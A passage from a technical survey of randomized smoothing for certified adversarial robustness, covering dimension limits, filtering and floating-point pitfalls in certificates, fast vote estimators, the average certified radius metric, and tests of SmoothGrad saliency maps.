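However, the constant in their theorem is small. For a 224 by 224 image, a limit of 8 brightness steps and a vote of 90% to 10%, the theorem requires an average noise level of only 0.24, which networks handle well, whereas Gaussian noise would need σ = 9.5. The theorem describes how the noise must grow with dimension but does not rule out a useful ℓ∞ certificate at the image sizes now in use.

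Yang and colleagues allow any noise distribution, even one that varies from input to input. Their only assumption is that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise. They conclude that, in high dimension d, such a certificate cannot have non-trivial accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order d^(1/p − 1/2), or 1/√d for the ℓ∞ norm. They regard the result of Blum and colleagues as indirect evidence, because heavy noise per pixel does not by itself show that a classifier is useless.

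### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that high resolution is less of a problem than it seems. They showed a hummingbird photograph at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the larger picture but not in the smaller one.

The proof uses average pooling, which replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its mean. If a base model for small images works at noise level σ, the same model can classify images with twice the width and height after pooling. The mean of four independent noise values has half their standard deviation, so the large images can have noise of 2σ while the base model still receives noise of σ. The votes are the same as before and the noise level on the input is twice as high, so the ℓ2 radius doubles.

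But √d also doubles, so under this argument higher resolution leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

The two sides disagree about what a base model can still recognise when σ grows in proportion to √d. Kumar and colleagues hold σ fixed and warn that much larger noise may ruin accuracy, since pixel values have a limited range. Blum and colleagues likewise compare the noise in one pixel with that pixel's range. Cohen and colleagues assume that information about the class is spread over many pixels, so a network can average out the noise.

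An extreme case shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose every image is entirely black or entirely white, with all values 0 or all values 1, and the base model predicts by average brightness. At 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 78 has a standard deviation 78 times the full range of a pixel, but averaging over 150,528 values reduces it to 0.2. The base model is still right on 99.4% of the noisy copies, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 194 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, half the brightness range. This ℓ∞ radius would be the same at any resolution. The limit of Yang and colleagues therefore applies only to datasets where a classifier must also distinguish images by finer differences.

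Real photographs lie between these cases. At σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues measured an ordinary accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 44% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. This suggests that ImageNet's larger images tolerate more noise, although the two tests also differ in their networks and photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet still fell as σ rose, so the noise destroys some of the detail that identifies an object.

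### Adding the gradient to the vote share

The limits for certificates based on votes assume that only the votes are known about the base model. Measuring the gradient of the smoothed model can rule out the half-space, which is the most fragile base model consistent with the votes. Certificates that use such information are called second-order or higher-order. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites early work on both.

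Suppose the gradient of the vote share is zero at x. Repeating the Neyman–Pearson argument with this extra condition gives a different worst case, in which class A fills a slab between two parallel boundaries at equal distances from x. Each boundary then cuts off only half of the votes against A, so it must be further away than the single boundary of a half-space. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the ℓ2 radii are:

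| Vote share of the top class | Votes only | Votes and a zero gradient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 170% |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 11% |

Gradient information increases the ℓ2 radius most when the gradient is zero, so it cannot produce larger gains than these. The gains are smallest for confident predictions, whose radii are already large.

The ℓ∞ radius can gain far more in the opposite situation, when the gradient has the greatest length possible for the observed vote share. The base model must then be a half-space, and the gradient w gives its direction. The exact ℓ∞ radius is R‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. If w is equally large on 100 entries and zero elsewhere, this is R/10 instead of R/388. At R = 0.64, the guarantee rises from 0.42 to 16 brightness steps. This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' result,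 because it uses the gradient as well as the class probabilities.

Real networks fall between the two extremes, so they would gain less. Measuring the direction of the gradient also takes a lot of computation, because Stein's identity requires hundreds of thousands of noisy copies for an image this size.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Average pooling is a projection, which keeps some features of an image and discards the rest. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) projects the input onto a low-dimensional space and adds the noise there. The aim is to remove features that vary little in the data but that an attacker could exploit. Earlier defences that reduced the dimension with principal component analysis or autoencoders seemed to improve robustness but offered no guarantees.

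After a projection P, the certificate limits only the length of Pδ, the part of the perturbation δ that survives the projection. The certified region is therefore a cylinder rather than a ball, and it extends without limit in every direction that P discards. This makes the certified volume much larger, but how much it helps against an attacker depends on the attack.

When block averaging projects an image from 224 by 224 to 56 by 56 pixels, its effect on a perturbation that changes every color value by ε depends on the signs of the changes. If the signs are random, most of the change cancels within the blocks, and the remaining part has a length of about 97ε instead of 388ε, so the same certificate covers an ε four times as large. If the attacker brightens the whole image by ε, nothing cancels and the length remains 388ε. The ℓ∞ guarantee has to cover this attack too, so it does not improve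 for any projection that preserves overall brightness.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also moves the smoothing to lower-dimensional spaces. Its method is unrelated to the dual smoothing of Sun and colleagues, which chooses a noise level for each image. The paper aims to improve ℓ2 certificates and is motivated by the claim that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the dimension grows. The 2020 limits shrink with dimension only for ℓp norms with p above 2, so for the ℓ2 norm, a lower dimension can help only if it makes the noisy inputs easier to classify.

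### Discarding unsuitable noisy copies

Some systems discard noisy copies that are not valid inputs, or on which the base model is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. This raises the winning class's vote share and therefore the apparent certified radius. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the higher share into the usual formula can give a false certificate.

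The theorem of Cohen and colleagues limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the center of the noise moves. If a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies of an input and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, the event "kept and given this label" has a probability of 9%. The 90% is this probability divided by the probability of keeping a copy, which also changes as the input moves.

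In one of their examples the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system keeps noisy values below −1, which it labels 0, and values above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the kept votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using the probabilities among all copies, 18.4% and 13.6%, gives the correct radius:

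(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1.

The usual formula remains valid if the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The images with all pixel values from 0 to 1 form a convex region, so discarding noisy copies outside this range would be sound, but it would be useless in high dimension. Even for a uniformly mid-grey 224 by 224 image at σ = 0.25, the chance that all 150,528 noisy values stay in range is below 1 in 10^3,000. Clipping the values to the range keeps every copy and is also sound, because the clipping counts as part of the base model.

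Khilji and colleagues tested AuditVotes, a method that keeps a noisy copy only if the base model's top softmax score exceeds 0.9. With its CIFAR-10 network, the AuditVotes formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% at radius 0.5. A valid certificate for the same filtered classifier gave 32.0%, and smoothing without a filter gave 39.2%. They also searched for failures around 128 images and confirmed 12 cases where the prediction changed inside the reported radius.

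For some filters, a better certificate is possible. If the kept noise never spreads more widely than the original noise in any direction, the divergence argument of Li and colleagues applies directly to the shares among kept copies. Khilji and colleagues built such a filter from CIFAR-10 training images and tested it on 2,000 images from a similar dataset, CIFAR-10.2, at σ = 0.25:

| Certificate | Correctly certified at radius 0.2 | Correctly certified at radius 0.5 |
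|---|---|---|
| Filter, probabilities among all copies | 725 | 0 |
| Filter, divergence argument | 892 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The divergence argument recovers much of what the filter loses, without extra runs of the model, but ordinary smoothing still certifies more images at both radii. In these tests, therefore, discarding noisy copies has not produced a larger valid guarantee.

### Word swaps instead of pixel changes

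An attacker on a text classifier replaces words, and a word cannot change by a small amount. But a text model first looks up a vector for each word, called its embedding. Adding Gaussian noise to these vectors gives an ordinary certificate, whose radius R limits the total ℓ2 change across all the embeddings in a text.

To translate the radius into word swaps, list the permitted substitutes for each word and find the distance from its embedding to the furthest one. If D₁, …, D_k are the k largest of these distances in the text, no k swaps can change the prediction as long as

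√(D₁² + … + D_k²) < R.

If all the distances equal D, the certificate covers k swaps when k < (R/D)². A radius of 2.5D, for example, covers six swaps. This number does not depend on the length of the text. Swaps avoid the √d loss of the ℓ∞ norm because the attacker changes a few words a lot instead of every entry a little. Inserting or deleting a word, however, moves every later word to a new position and can change nearly all the vectors after it.

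Noise strong enough to cover a swap also makes the words harder to tell apart. With 100,000 unanimous votes, covering one swap requires σ of at least D/3.81, or 0.26D. With that much noise, a noisy embedding is closer to a given substitute than to the original word 3% of the time. Covering four swaps requires twice the noise, which raises the chance to 17%. A word usually has many neighbours at similar distances, so the model has to rely on the surrounding words to identify the original.

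A certified radius for embeddings is informative only when compared with the distances between words. Multiplying all the embeddings and the noise by ten, then dividing by ten in the model's first layer, makes the radius ten times as large but protects against the same word swaps. The certificate is also stricter than necessary, because it covers every point within the radius, and almost none of those points is the embedding of a word.

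## Estimating and reporting the average soundly (since 2022)

Understanding a model requires an estimate close to the true vote share, but certifying its prediction requires a lower bound that exceeds the true share only with a small, stated probability. Suppose the true share is 0.90 and a fast method returns 0.95. The error may not matter for understanding the model, but at σ = 0.5 it raises the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.82, and the prediction may change for inputs between those two distances.

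### Average-case robustness

Han and colleagues work on the estimate. For a base model with scores f₁, …, f_C that predicts class t at x, their average-case robustness is

p_robust(x) = P(f_t(x + ε) > f_i(x + ε) for every other class i), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

This is the vote share of the class that the base model predicts at x without noise. It equals p_A except where the smoothed model predicts a different class, for example in a small region of one class surrounded by another.

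If a class wins a true share p of the votes, estimating that share from n noisy copies has a typical random error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.9, the error is 3 percentage points with 100 copies and 0.3 points with the roughly 10,000 that Han and colleagues needed for small image networks. Using 10,000 copies for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 takes 100 million runs of the model.

A two-class linear model needs no sampling, because its vote share depends only on σ and the distance to the boundary. That distance is c/‖u‖, where c is the difference between the two scores at x and u the difference between their weight vectors, so

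p_robust(x) = Φ(c/(σ‖u‖)).

For u = (3, 4), c = 1 and σ = 0.25, this is Φ(1/(0.25 × 5)) = Φ(0.8), or 0.79.

With more than two classes, a noisy copy keeps the prediction only if class t scores higher than every other class. The probability of this depends on the angles between the decision boundaries. If class t scores higher than each of two other classes on 79% of the copies, it scores higher than both on 62% when the boundaries are perpendicular, on 79% when they coincide, and on 58% when they lie on opposite sides of x. Han and colleagues therefore use the distribution function of a normally distributed vector that has one entry for each other class and whose correlations encode these angles. Computing this function still takes some sampling, but for CIFAR-10 the samples have 9 dimensions instead of 3,072, and the network doesn't have to be run on them.

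### Two straight-line approximations

For a neural network, the Taylor estimator replaces the score difference g_i = f_t − f_i for each other class i with its tangent at x. With two classes, the estimate is Φ(g(x)/(σ‖∇g(x)‖)). It needs only the scores and gradients at x, but the tangent can approximate the function poorly over the range of the noise.

The second estimator, MMSE (minimum mean squared error), instead uses the best-fitting straight line over the noise. Because SmoothGrad is equivalent to linear fitting, the line's slope is the average gradient, and its height at x is the average score difference. Both are estimated from a few noisy copies of x.

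For g(x) = 0.1 + x + 0.05 sin(50x) at x = 0 with σ = 0.1, the exact vote share is 0.88. The tangent has slope 3.5, so the Taylor estimator gives Φ(0.1/0.35) = 0.61. The slope averaged over the noise is 1, so the MMSE estimator gives Φ(1) = 0.84.

Averaging also captures a shift that the tangent misses. If g contains a term 0.01‖ε‖², noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 0.31 to the score difference on almost every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, because the copies all lie at nearly the same distance from the original. The MMSE estimator includes this shift in the average score. Han and colleagues' error bounds for quadratic boundaries show the same advantage, since the Taylor bound grows with the largest curvature, while the MMSE bound grows only with the difference between the largest and the mean curvature.

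They also replace the normal distribution function with 1/(1 + Σ exp(−z_i)), where z_i is g_i divided by σ times the length of its gradient. This approximation is fast and differentiable, and it closely matched the original on a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.05. But individual values can be well off. For two classes and z = 0.8, it gives 0.69 instead of 0.79.

### Accuracy, speed and differences between classes

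Han and colleagues compared the estimators against vote counts from 10,000 noisy copies on four image datasets. On a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, the MMSE estimator was the most accurate, closely followed by the Taylor estimator. Both became less accurate as σ grew, but they stayed accurate at higher noise levels for networks trained with a gradient penalty, which makes a network closer to linear. The softmax score, which many people read as the model's confidence, was a poor substitute, partly because it doesn't depend on σ.

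On a graphics card, 50 images at σ = 0.1 took 19 minutes 56 seconds with the vote count, 6 seconds with the MMSE estimator and 2 seconds with the Taylor estimator. The estimators were therefore about 200 and 600 times faster, although the paper's text reports factors of only 17 and 35. The MMSE timing used 5 noisy copies but the accuracy tests used 500, so the speed and accuracy come from different settings. The vote count also seems slow at 24 seconds per image for 10,000 copies, since Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image through a 110-layer network in 15 seconds.

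The estimates differed widely between classes. The CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on airplanes, and a network for clothing images was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers. The MMSE estimates and the vote counts gave similar distributions for each class. Within a class, the least robust images tended to show an object in neutral colours against a similar background, while the most robust ones were bright and high in contrast. Han and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with high MMSE estimates from those with low ones, and it was right 92% of the time. The same network was right only 58% of the time when telling high softmax scores from low ones, so average-case robustness is more closely tied to visible features of the image than the softmax score is.

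### How many copies a guarantee needs

None of these estimators can certify a prediction, because nobody knows how far off the straight-line approximation is for a given network and input. Sampling has a known error, but the standard procedure, CERTIFY, draws 100,000 noisy copies of every input, even when the answer is clear much earlier.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, starts by asking whether the prediction is robust at a chosen radius r. It is if p_A, the true share of noisy copies that vote for the predicted class, exceeds Φ(r/σ), which is 0.841 for r = σ = 0.5. The number of copies needed to certify this depends mainly on how close p_A is to the threshold. At α = 0.001, 40 copies are enough if they all vote for the same class, but if p_A is 0.85, about 17,000 copies give only an even chance of a certificate.

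But stopping as soon as the confidence limit looks high enough is not valid, because each look at the votes is another chance to be wrong, and the combined failure probability can far exceed α. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which update the interval as votes come in and guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals simultaneously contain the true share. One construction updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2^k copies it allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these sum to α over all k ≥ 1. In the example, unanimous votes yield a certificate at 64 copies, where the lower limit is 0.847.

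An input near the threshold can need more copies than before, because each check uses only part of α. But sampling can continue beyond 100,000 copies if the result is still undecided. CERTIFY cannot do this, since its single test uses all of α.

Another construction uses bets on the votes. If a proposed vote share is correct, a gambler betting at the fair odds it implies has at most an α chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1/α. The proposed share can therefore be ruled out as soon as the bets win that much.

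Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson limit for a fixed sample. Because n copies can produce only n + 1 different counts, the usual limit is lower than necessary for most true shares. If the true share is above α^(1/n), the limit never fails, although it is allowed to fail with probability α. The improved version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and includes only a fraction W of the observed count's probability, which never lowers the limit. After n unanimous votes, the limit becomes (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and W = 0.5, this raises the largest radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

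Both changes keep the guarantee for each input at the same α. Bounding the runner-up's vote share separately also keeps it, and Delattre and colleagues describe this as most helpful at high noise levels. *RRISE* (2026) lists other ways to use fewer noisy copies, such as giving easy inputs a smaller budget and reusing results between related classifiers.

A small fixed sample also keeps the guarantee valid but lowers the largest possible radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses 200 noisy copies because each requires a run of a large language model. This limits the radius to at most 1.83σ, or 0.46 at σ = 0.25. The lowest median radius Li reports is about 0.45, so at that noise level the sample size, not the model, probably limited the radius.

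### Predicting the votes instead of counting them

Not sampling the network at all saves more computation. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to predict the votes that sampling would produce. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the predicted radius was too large on 19% to 23% of the test images, by about 30% on average, so the method gives an estimate of the radius rather than a lower bound.

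*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* claims a certificate for each input without running the network on noisy copies. The method, LBS, takes these steps:

1. Run the network once on the original input and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small input changes.
2. Treat this response as linear, so that Gaussian noise on the input gives approximately Gaussian logits. Add some uncertainty about the weights of the final layer.
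3. Replace the resulting distribution of softmax scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 sets of scores from the Dirichlet distribution, which is cheap, and count how often the top class has the highest score.
5. Compute a confidence limit from this count and put it into the usual radius formula.

The confidence limit accounts only for the random draws in step 4, not for the errors in steps 2 and 3, which more draws cannot reduce. The paper's error theorem bounds the gap between the Gaussian-based distribution and the Dirichlet by a constant times the spread of the logits. Because the constant is unspecified, the bound gives no number to subtract from the vote share. It also leaves out the error from the linear approximation in step 2.

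The paper's own comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how large these errors are. All rows use σ = 0.5, and accuracies are in per cent:

| Method | Base model trained on | Certified at radius 0 | Certified at radius 0.5 | Seconds per image | Guarantee for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 noisy copies | noisy images | 63.4 | 41.4 | 9.8 | yes |
| Voráček, betting | noisy images | 63.6 | 40.9 | 1.2 | yes |
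| Bhardwaj and colleagues | noisy images | 66.4 | 48.1 | 0.4 | no |
| 100,000 noisy copies | clean images | 8.4 | 0.8 | 9.8 | yes |
| LBS | clean images | 85.4 | 81.1 | 0.7 | not established |

The last two rows concern the same kind of network, trained without noise. When the network classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the correct class has a certified majority on 8.4% of the images. LBS reports such a majority on 85.4%. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 77 points with so many copies, so LBS must be reporting a majority that the smoothed model does not have on most of these images. Noise of σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, and a linear approximation made at the image may not hold that far away.

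The smoothing theorem also does not certify LBS's own predictions, because it compares the votes of one fixed function under shifted noise, whereas LBS builds a new approximation at every input. Like the Taylor estimator, LBS may still be useful for quickly describing how the network behaves very close to an image. Voráček's method keeps the guarantee and matches the accuracy of ordinary certification in an eighth of the time.

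### A guarantee on average over inputs

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly gives up the guarantee for each input. Its method, ProxC, approves predictions using a rule that needs little compute, such as requiring the top score on one noisy copy to exceed a threshold λ. An approval is false if an attacker has changed the prediction from what it was on the clean input. ProxC limits the average rate of false approvals over future inputs to a chosen level α, here 5%.

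Setting λ requires unlabelled images drawn from the same distribution as future clean inputs and not used in training. Running the full smoothing certificate on these calibration images shows where an approval could be false. Conformal risk control, a general method for choosing thresholds from such a sample, then selects the lowest λ that keeps the rate of possible false approvals low enough.

Future inputs may be perturbed, though, unlike the calibration images. ProxC therefore applies the smoothing bound to the risk itself. A perturbation of length r can raise a false-approval probability q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, calibrating to a false-approval rate of 2.7% keeps the rate under attack below 5%.

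On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing ran the network on 2,000 noisy copies of each image and certified 70.1% of the predictions at r = 0.14, counting both correct and incorrect ones. ProxC approved 56.1% with 51 runs, 50 to choose the class and one for its own check. When the images ProxC rejected went on to full certification, the combined method approved 72.4% but needed 829 runs on average. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%.

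The 5% limit is an average over inputs, noise and possible calibration samples, so the rate of false approvals for a particular calibration sample can exceed it. The limit also does not apply to each class separately. If a class makes up 4% of the inputs, all of its approvals could be false without exceeding the limit. False approvals are counted as a share of all inputs, and their share of the approved inputs can be higher, up to 9% if the rule approves 56% of inputs. This may be acceptable for a system that handles many routine inputs, but a person who depends on a single prediction gets no assurance about it.

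### How rounding can make a certificate false

A certificate can be false even when the confidence limit is correct, if the computer doesn't carry out the calculation that the theorem describes. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of every addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses this rounding to construct a false certificate.

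Their base model takes a single number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. On a computer, a noisy copy of a is a rounded sum of a and noise, so it practically always passes the test. Noisy copies of 0 often have finer digits that the rounding destroys, and only 46% of them pass. The smoothed model therefore predicts 1 at a and 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 away. Yet at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, or 1.26 with a more cautious confidence limit.

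The smoothing proof relies on overlap between the noise around two nearby inputs, meaning that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other. Rounding removes much of this overlap when the input has many dimensions. Voráček and Hein found that if a pixel value changes by two brightness steps, there is at most a 99% chance that its noisy version could have come from either original. If 1,536 of the values in a CIFAR-10 image change this much, the chance for the whole image is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. A base model can therefore use the last digits of the noisy values to tell which image the noise was added to.

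Voráček and Hein extended the construction to a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they sorted into two classes. The standard procedure certifies all 1,000 as correct at radius 3, although each has an adversarial example within distance 1. Such a model needs only linear layers and ReLUs. They warn that a company could use one to fake certificates on a test set known in advance.

The repair makes use of the fact that image files store whole brightness steps. It has two parts:

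1. Round every noisy value to a whole step before it reaches the network. The rounding counts as part of the base model, so the theorem still applies.
2. Draw these rounded values directly, instead of adding noise and then rounding. Their probabilities can be computed to any precision, and a random 64-bit integer selects the value.

Rounding alone would not be enough, because the software that generates normal random numbers has rounding errors too. With the repair, there is less than a 4 in a million chance that any value in 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture is affected. In the one-dimensional example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82.

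The repair adds almost no computing time if all images share the same noise. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with the repair and 9.82 without it, but 31.7 seconds when every image had fresh noise. Sharing the noise keeps the failure probability for each image at α, but the failures are no longer independent. On ordinary trained networks, the certified accuracies with and without the repair differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Rounding has therefore probably not distorted published results much, but only the repaired procedure rules out such distortion.

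### Why the average certified radius misleads

A single number can give a misleading summary even of valid certificates. Many papers report the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven claimed the best results based on ACR, although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

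A classifier that always returns the same class can have an ACR as large as one likes. Its votes are unanimous, so its radius is always the largest that the sample size allows, and this grows without limit as the number of copies increases. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image. For two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the ACRs are as follows (the last row extends the calculation to the usual sample size):

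| Noisy copies | Always the same class | 90% of the votes correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and the useless classifier stays ahead from 200 copies on. Raising σ also inflates its score, because its output doesn't depend on the noise. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies, its ACR is 0.38σ, or 0.95 at σ = 2.5, which is higher than any trained model in the study achieved at σ of 1 or below.

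ACR also rewards improvements on images that are already easy. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. A misclassified image adds nothing until the correct class gets more than half the votes, and its share would have to rise from zero to 76% to add the same 0.7.

To test whether this bias explains progress in training methods, Sun and colleagues trained a network to do well on easy images. After an initial phase, they discarded the images with few correct votes, showed the network the easiest of the remaining ones more often, and searched for noise that still made the network misclassify them. The method gave the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet, it reproduced 85% to 97% of the improvement that earlier methods had made over plain noise training.

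The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show what ACR hides. CAT-RS is an earlier method that uses different training losses for easy and hard images. The last four columns give certified accuracy in per cent at each radius:

| Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed model | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
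| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Training for easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

As ACR rises, ordinary accuracy falls by more than nine points, while certified accuracy at radius 1.5 triples. Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real progress, but they object that a single average hides the loss on hard images.

When the number of copies and α are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. When the sampling budget may vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of the correct class's vote share, measured with a large sample such as 100,000 copies. Of two models smoothed at the same σ, the better one has more images above every vote share from one half to 1. If neither model has more images above every share in that range, the choice depends on which radius matters.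 In their example, a face recognition system with a high ACR never learns to recognise certain people. The distribution would show those people's photographs as a group with almost no correct votes.

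## Whether the average still describes the original model

A certificate applies to the smoothed model, and the base model can predict a different class even at the certified input. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base model returns class B on an interval 0.01 wide centred on x and class A everywhere else. At σ = 0.15, a noisy copy of x falls inside the interval with probability 2Φ(0.005/0.15) − 1, or about 2.7%. Class A gets the other 97.3% of the votes, which gives a certified radius of about 0.29. The certificate is valid because the smoothed model predicts A everywhere within that distance of x, even though the base model predicts B at x itself.

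Running the base model once on the clean input would reveal this disagreement, but not a similar problem nearby. If the input lies 0.01 from the centre of the interval, both models predict A, and the vote share and radius are almost the same as before. Yet a perturbation of just over 0.005 changes the base model's prediction to B.

In high dimensions, the noisy samples can miss a small region where the base model predicts a different class. If the base model predicts class B within a ball of radius 0.005 around a CIFAR-10 image, practically no noisy copy of the image lands in that ball. With 100,000 unanimous votes for class A, the certified radius rises to 0.57, although the base model predicts B for the image itself.

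This matters only when the base model stays in use, because users of a deployed smoothed model never receive the base model's answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a small change to a loan application can reverse a bank's decision has to examine the model that the bank runs. If the auditor smooths that model, the resulting certificate applies to a smoothed model that nobody uses. The certified radius therefore doesn't describe the base model, although the vote share still does, since the base model returns A on 97.3% of noisy copies at σ = 0.15.

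### Two readings of a noisy gradient

The same question applies to SmoothGrad, which is meant to explain the base model but whose map is the gradient of the soft-smoothed model. Whether this is a fault depends on the nature of the fluctuations in the raw gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that fluctuations in the gradient are an artefact that hides what the model depends on. Sarpong and Commey describe an extreme form called gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients at different inputs become nearly independent of one another, like white noise. The effect grows with depth. A raw gradient then describes only the effect of input changes much smaller than any a person would notice or ask about.

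The opposite view is that the fluctuations are part of how the model behaves. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that ReLU networks make sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so changing one pixel can be enough to fool them. A smoothed map describes a model with gentler transitions, which might not fail in this way. They also warn that smoothing can produce the same explanation for models that behave differently. For example, the rippled line x + 0.01 sin(500x) has practically the same averaged derivative at σ = 0.01 as the straight line x.

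A function with two inputs shows what the two sides disagree about:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.05 sin(50x₂).

At the point (0, 0), the raw gradient is (1, 2.5), which ranks x₂ as more important. SmoothGrad at σ = 0.05 gives (1, 0.11), which ranks x₁ as more important. Increasing x₁ alone by 0.03 raises the score by 0.03, while increasing x₂ alone by the same amount raises it by 0.05. Increasing x₁ alone by 0.2 raises the score by 0.2, but no change in x₂ alone can raise it by more than 0.05. The raw gradient therefore ranks the inputs correctly for changes below 0.05, and SmoothGrad ranks them correctly for larger changes.

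Someone looking for weaknesses an attacker could exploit needs the first ranking, while someone asking which parts of a photograph support its label probably needs the second. However, the case for averaging is weaker for images than this example suggests, because SmoothGrad's noise changes every pixel at once and produces pictures unlike the training data, and few people who ask about a photograph want to know about such changes.

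### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the model-randomisation test, the experimenter replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. In the data-randomisation test, the experimenter trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise its training set, so its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the true labels.

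Sarpong and Commey list the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as passing both tests. Guided Backpropagation fails both, since its maps look much the same when the network's weights are random. The sharp detail that impressed people in 2017 therefore comes largely from the image and the network's architecture.

A related test checks whether a map depends on the class it is supposed to explain. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Satkiewicz and colleagues compared each map with the map for another, randomly chosen class. With ResNet50, the average similarity was 0.03 for the raw gradient and 0.02 for SmoothGrad (lower is better), so averaging over noise did not make the maps for different classes more alike.

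These tests can expose a bad method, but they can't show that a map is right. A method that explained the wrong class would also pass, because its maps would change once the weights were random. The tests also give no basis for choosing between the two views of the fluctuations. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad both pass, because the smoothed model is built from the base model's weights.

### Removing pixels and retraining

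A more direct test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. But an image with thousands of blanked pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the prediction may fall because the image looks strange. Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate the two causes:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
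2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its test accuracy.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

The new network was trained on blanked images, so they are no longer unlike its training data. If its accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the pixels selected using the map carry information about the class.

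On this test, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad beat random removal, but plain SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did not.

The two-input function suggests why squaring matters. At σ = 0.05, the average squared gradient is 1 for x₁ and 3.1 for x₂. Squared SmoothGrad therefore ranks x₂ first, as the raw gradient does, because fluctuations that cancel in a plain average add up after squaring. This favours the view that the fluctuations carry information. Squared SmoothGrad passes the test even though it is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Plain SmoothGrad, which is exactly the gradient of the smoothed model, fails it.

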